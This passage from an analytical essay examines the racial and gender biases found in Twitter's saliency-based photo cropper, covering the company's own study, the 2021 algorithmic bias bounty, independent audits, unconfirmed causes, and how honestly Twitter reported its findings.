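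The researchers' margin of error of 1 percentage point covers the random choice of pairs, but not the limited number of photographs from which they drew them. The model selected the White man over the Black man in 52 per cent of pairs, based on 606 photographs of White men and 1,348 of Black men. A rough calculation puts the margin for groups of that size at nearly 3 points, so this difference might depend on which celebrities happened to be in the collection, though the larger differences are less likely to.

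The study also recorded only where the top score fell. Two people standing side by side may both fit in a wide preview, so the figures do not measure how often the cropper cut anyone out of the pictures users actually posted.

### A prize for finding more faults

Twitter (2021) then invited outsiders to look for harms that its own team had missed. It shared the model and cropping code again, accepted entries from 30 July to 6 August, and offered prizes of $500 to $3,500.

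The winner was Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland. A Guardian report reposted on skimmth.is says he used software to generate artificial faces, then made versions that were almost identical but differed in skin tone, width, age or how feminine they looked. He ran them through the cropper's network to see which versions it favoured. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian wins $3,500 for finding algorithmic bias in Twitter’s photo-cropping system* quotes him as saying that it preferred people who "appear slim, young, of light or warm skin color and smooth skin texture". Sims, in *Twitter's image crop algorithm prefers younger, lighter, more feminine faces, study finds*, puts the preference for lighter skin at 37 per cent of cases. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often darker skin was preferred and how often the change made no difference.

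Kulynych's method is a better way to find out what the network responds to than comparing celebrities, because two celebrities differ in their clothes, pose and background as well as their skin. If the score of an artificial face rises from 0.50 to 0.53 when the software lightens only the skin, the lighter skin must have raised it. The main weakness is that the software may change several things at once, for example by smoothing a face while making it look younger.

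Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* lists some of the other findings. The network rarely chose people with white hair in group photographs, and it favored English over Arabic script in memes and light-skinned emojis over dark ones. One entrant showed that users could avoid the cropping by adding a border to their pictures. Tech Brew reports that the team had eight entries a few hours before the deadline, four times as many the next morning, and less than 48 hours to grade them. The competition was therefore not a thorough check of each result.

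### How much the results depend on the pictures

An independent audit found much larger differences than Twitter had. Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, used portraits from an academic collection in which lighting, expression and clothing are controlled. They copied the format of the Obama and McConnell picture, with a face at each end and a white block in the middle, and made 500 pictures for each pairing. This is how often the White person won:

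| Pair | Twitter's study | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|
| White woman and Black man | 63.5% | 89.6% |
| White woman and Black woman | 57% | 81.8% |
| White man and Black man | 52% | 58.8% |

Prabhu and colleagues warn that changing the shape of the picture, the lighting or the background could transform the audit's results, and that someone could exploit this to support almost any story. A single percentage for a cropper's bias therefore means little without a description of the pictures. They also ran the same pictures through croppers from Apple and Google and got very different preferences. Apple's chose the Black man over the White woman in 389 of 500 pictures.

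The same problem affected another complaint, that the cropper sometimes cut off a woman's head and showed her body. Yee and colleagues examined 100 tall photographs of women and 100 of men, and found that at most 3 previews in each group were centred somewhere other than the head. In those cases, the network had usually picked out a badge or a number on a sports jersey. Twitter told users in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) that it had found no evidence of "objectification bias".

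Prabhu and colleagues collected 336 full-length photographs of women at red-carpet events, where the backdrop is covered in logos. Twitter's cropper showed the body without the face, or nearly so, in 138 of them (41 per cent), with rates ranging from 19 to 79 per cent between events. Apple's model produced no such crops, and Google's left out part of the face in three. A logo at waist height often explained Twitter's crops, so Yee and colleagues may well have been right that the network was not selecting for women's bodies. But users were complaining about what they saw, and with this kind of picture they had good reason to. Yee and colleagues acknowledge that viewers do not know about the logo and may still find the preview demeaning.

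### Possible causes that nobody confirmed

By autumn 2021, anyone could read a good account of the cropper's design and a growing account of its behaviour, but neither explained why the network gave certain faces higher scores.

Yee and colleagues suspected that contrast helped explain the network's preferences. When they scored each photograph separately instead of joining two into one image, the preference for women remained. But the preference for White women over Black women shrank, and among men the racial preference reversed in favour of Black men. The network's racial preference therefore depended on what else was in the picture. Most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. Dark eyes also stand out more in a light face, and make-up can increase the contrast in women's faces. The researchers call these ideas "speculative and not yet conclusive".

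In 2020, Prabhu informally tested the network on 92 pairs of faces against a plain white background. It chose Black faces more often, which fits the idea that contrast with the surroundings affects the crop. The later audit fits less well. It put a large white block between the faces, which should have favoured darker skin if only contrast mattered, but the network chose White faces far more often. Twitter could have examined this by running the network on the same pairs of faces against black, grey and white backgrounds.

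After the competition, Twitter said that such biases "are often learned from the training data". That may be right. *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (2025) found that the performance of saliency models fell by around 40 per cent when they were applied to a different collection of eye-tracking data, and attributed close to 60 per cent of this gap to peculiarities of the collections. The recordings evidently affect a model strongly, though that research was not about race or gender. But Yee and colleagues had said they did not study whether the gaze recordings contributed to the disparities, and the competition entries that Twitter describes tested the finished model. To support its claim, Twitter would have needed to check whether the people in the recordings had looked more at lighter faces, or to retrain the network on different recordings.

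The preferences may also have arisen when engineers shrank the network. Prabhu raises this possibility for the logos in *Critique on "Image Cropping on Twitter"*, because other saliency models that he and his colleagues tried did not favor them as strongly. He also suspects that the third-party data mentioned in 2018 contributed, and he thinks Twitter never identified it. That data may just be the three public collections that Yee and colleagues name, which the company could easily have clarified.

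### Whether Twitter needed to know the cause

Twitter acted without waiting for an explanation. It promised to rely less on the cropper in October 2020, began testing uncropped previews in March 2021, and gave them to everyone on its iPhone and Android apps in May. Later that month it published the study, which showed the public the measured disparities for the first time. In September 2021, photographs of standard shape appeared whole in the main timeline on phones, but Twitter was still working on the website and on unusually long or wide pictures.

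Yee and colleagues argue that users should choose how their photographs are cropped, even if the network treats every group equally. Saliency-based cropping relies on the assumption that each picture has a best crop, or at least an acceptable one, which software can predict from where people look. They reject this assumption because the meaning of a crop depends on information the network does not have. Cutting one of two people out of a photograph of software engineers means something different from cutting one out of a photograph of criminals, and cutting out each group 50 per cent of the time would not correct either picture. The cropper also takes no account of how the person posting a photograph wants to present themselves.

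This argument makes the missing mechanism irrelevant to the decision, and I think rightly so for Twitter.

Showing the whole photograph was easy, and nobody depended on the cropper for their safety. The researchers describe drawbacks to the alternatives to automatic cropping. Very long pictures become unreadable when the software shrinks them to fit. Asking users to mark the most important point is a nuisance for those who don't care about the preview, although one tap would be enough for every preview shape.

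To repair the cropper, Twitter would have needed to know what caused its preference for some faces. New eye-tracking data would not have helped if the preference came from shrinking the network, and adjusting for contrast might not have helped if the people whose eye movements were recorded had simply looked at some faces more. Other companies that use the same recordings also have a reason to care about the cause, since Twitter's decision to stop cropping does not change their products.

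Google responded more narrowly to an unexplained fault in Google Photos, which labels people's pictures so that they can search them. In 2015 the service labelled two Black people as gorillas, and Google apologised and removed the label. Wired found in 2018 that searching for gorillas still returned nothing, and The New York Times got the same result in 2023. Removing the label prevented that insult, but users could no longer search for their photographs of real gorillas, and the public could not tell whether the network still confused Black people with gorillas. Twitter's solution was more complete because the network's scores no longer affect who is visible when a photograph appears whole.

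### What Twitter could have told its users

Twitter was more open than most companies would have been. It released a working model, which let Kulynych and others find preferences that the company's own study had not covered. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* calls the competition an unprecedented experiment in openness but says it fell far short of addressing the harms. Twitter declined to share the list of celebrity photographs, and Prabhu also complains that the study never mentioned the tests from before the launch.

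Twitter could be honest about the cropper without knowing its mechanism, but this gap in its knowledge limited what it could claim. In September 2020, the company could have told users that it had run 200 trials per comparison, that a test of this size would probably miss a preference of 54 to 46, and that it did not know why the network ranked one face above another. This reply would have been only slightly longer than the one Twitter gave, and users would have been unlikely to mistake it for evidence of fairness.

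Twitter's May 2021 announcement should have stated its results more plainly. It reported an "8% difference from demographic parity in favor of women", which many readers probably took to mean a gap of 8 percentage points between women and men. The gap was 16 points, because the model favored women in 58 per cent of the comparisons and men in 42. The announcement should also have said that the results came from portraits of celebrities and might be quite different for tall pictures or pictures with logos.

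In the announcement, Twitter gave no cause for the disparities, which was better than giving an untested one. Four months later, it pointed to the training data. It could have called this its leading suspicion and named the experiment that would test it. Yee and colleagues came close to doing this when they labelled their ideas about contrast as speculation.
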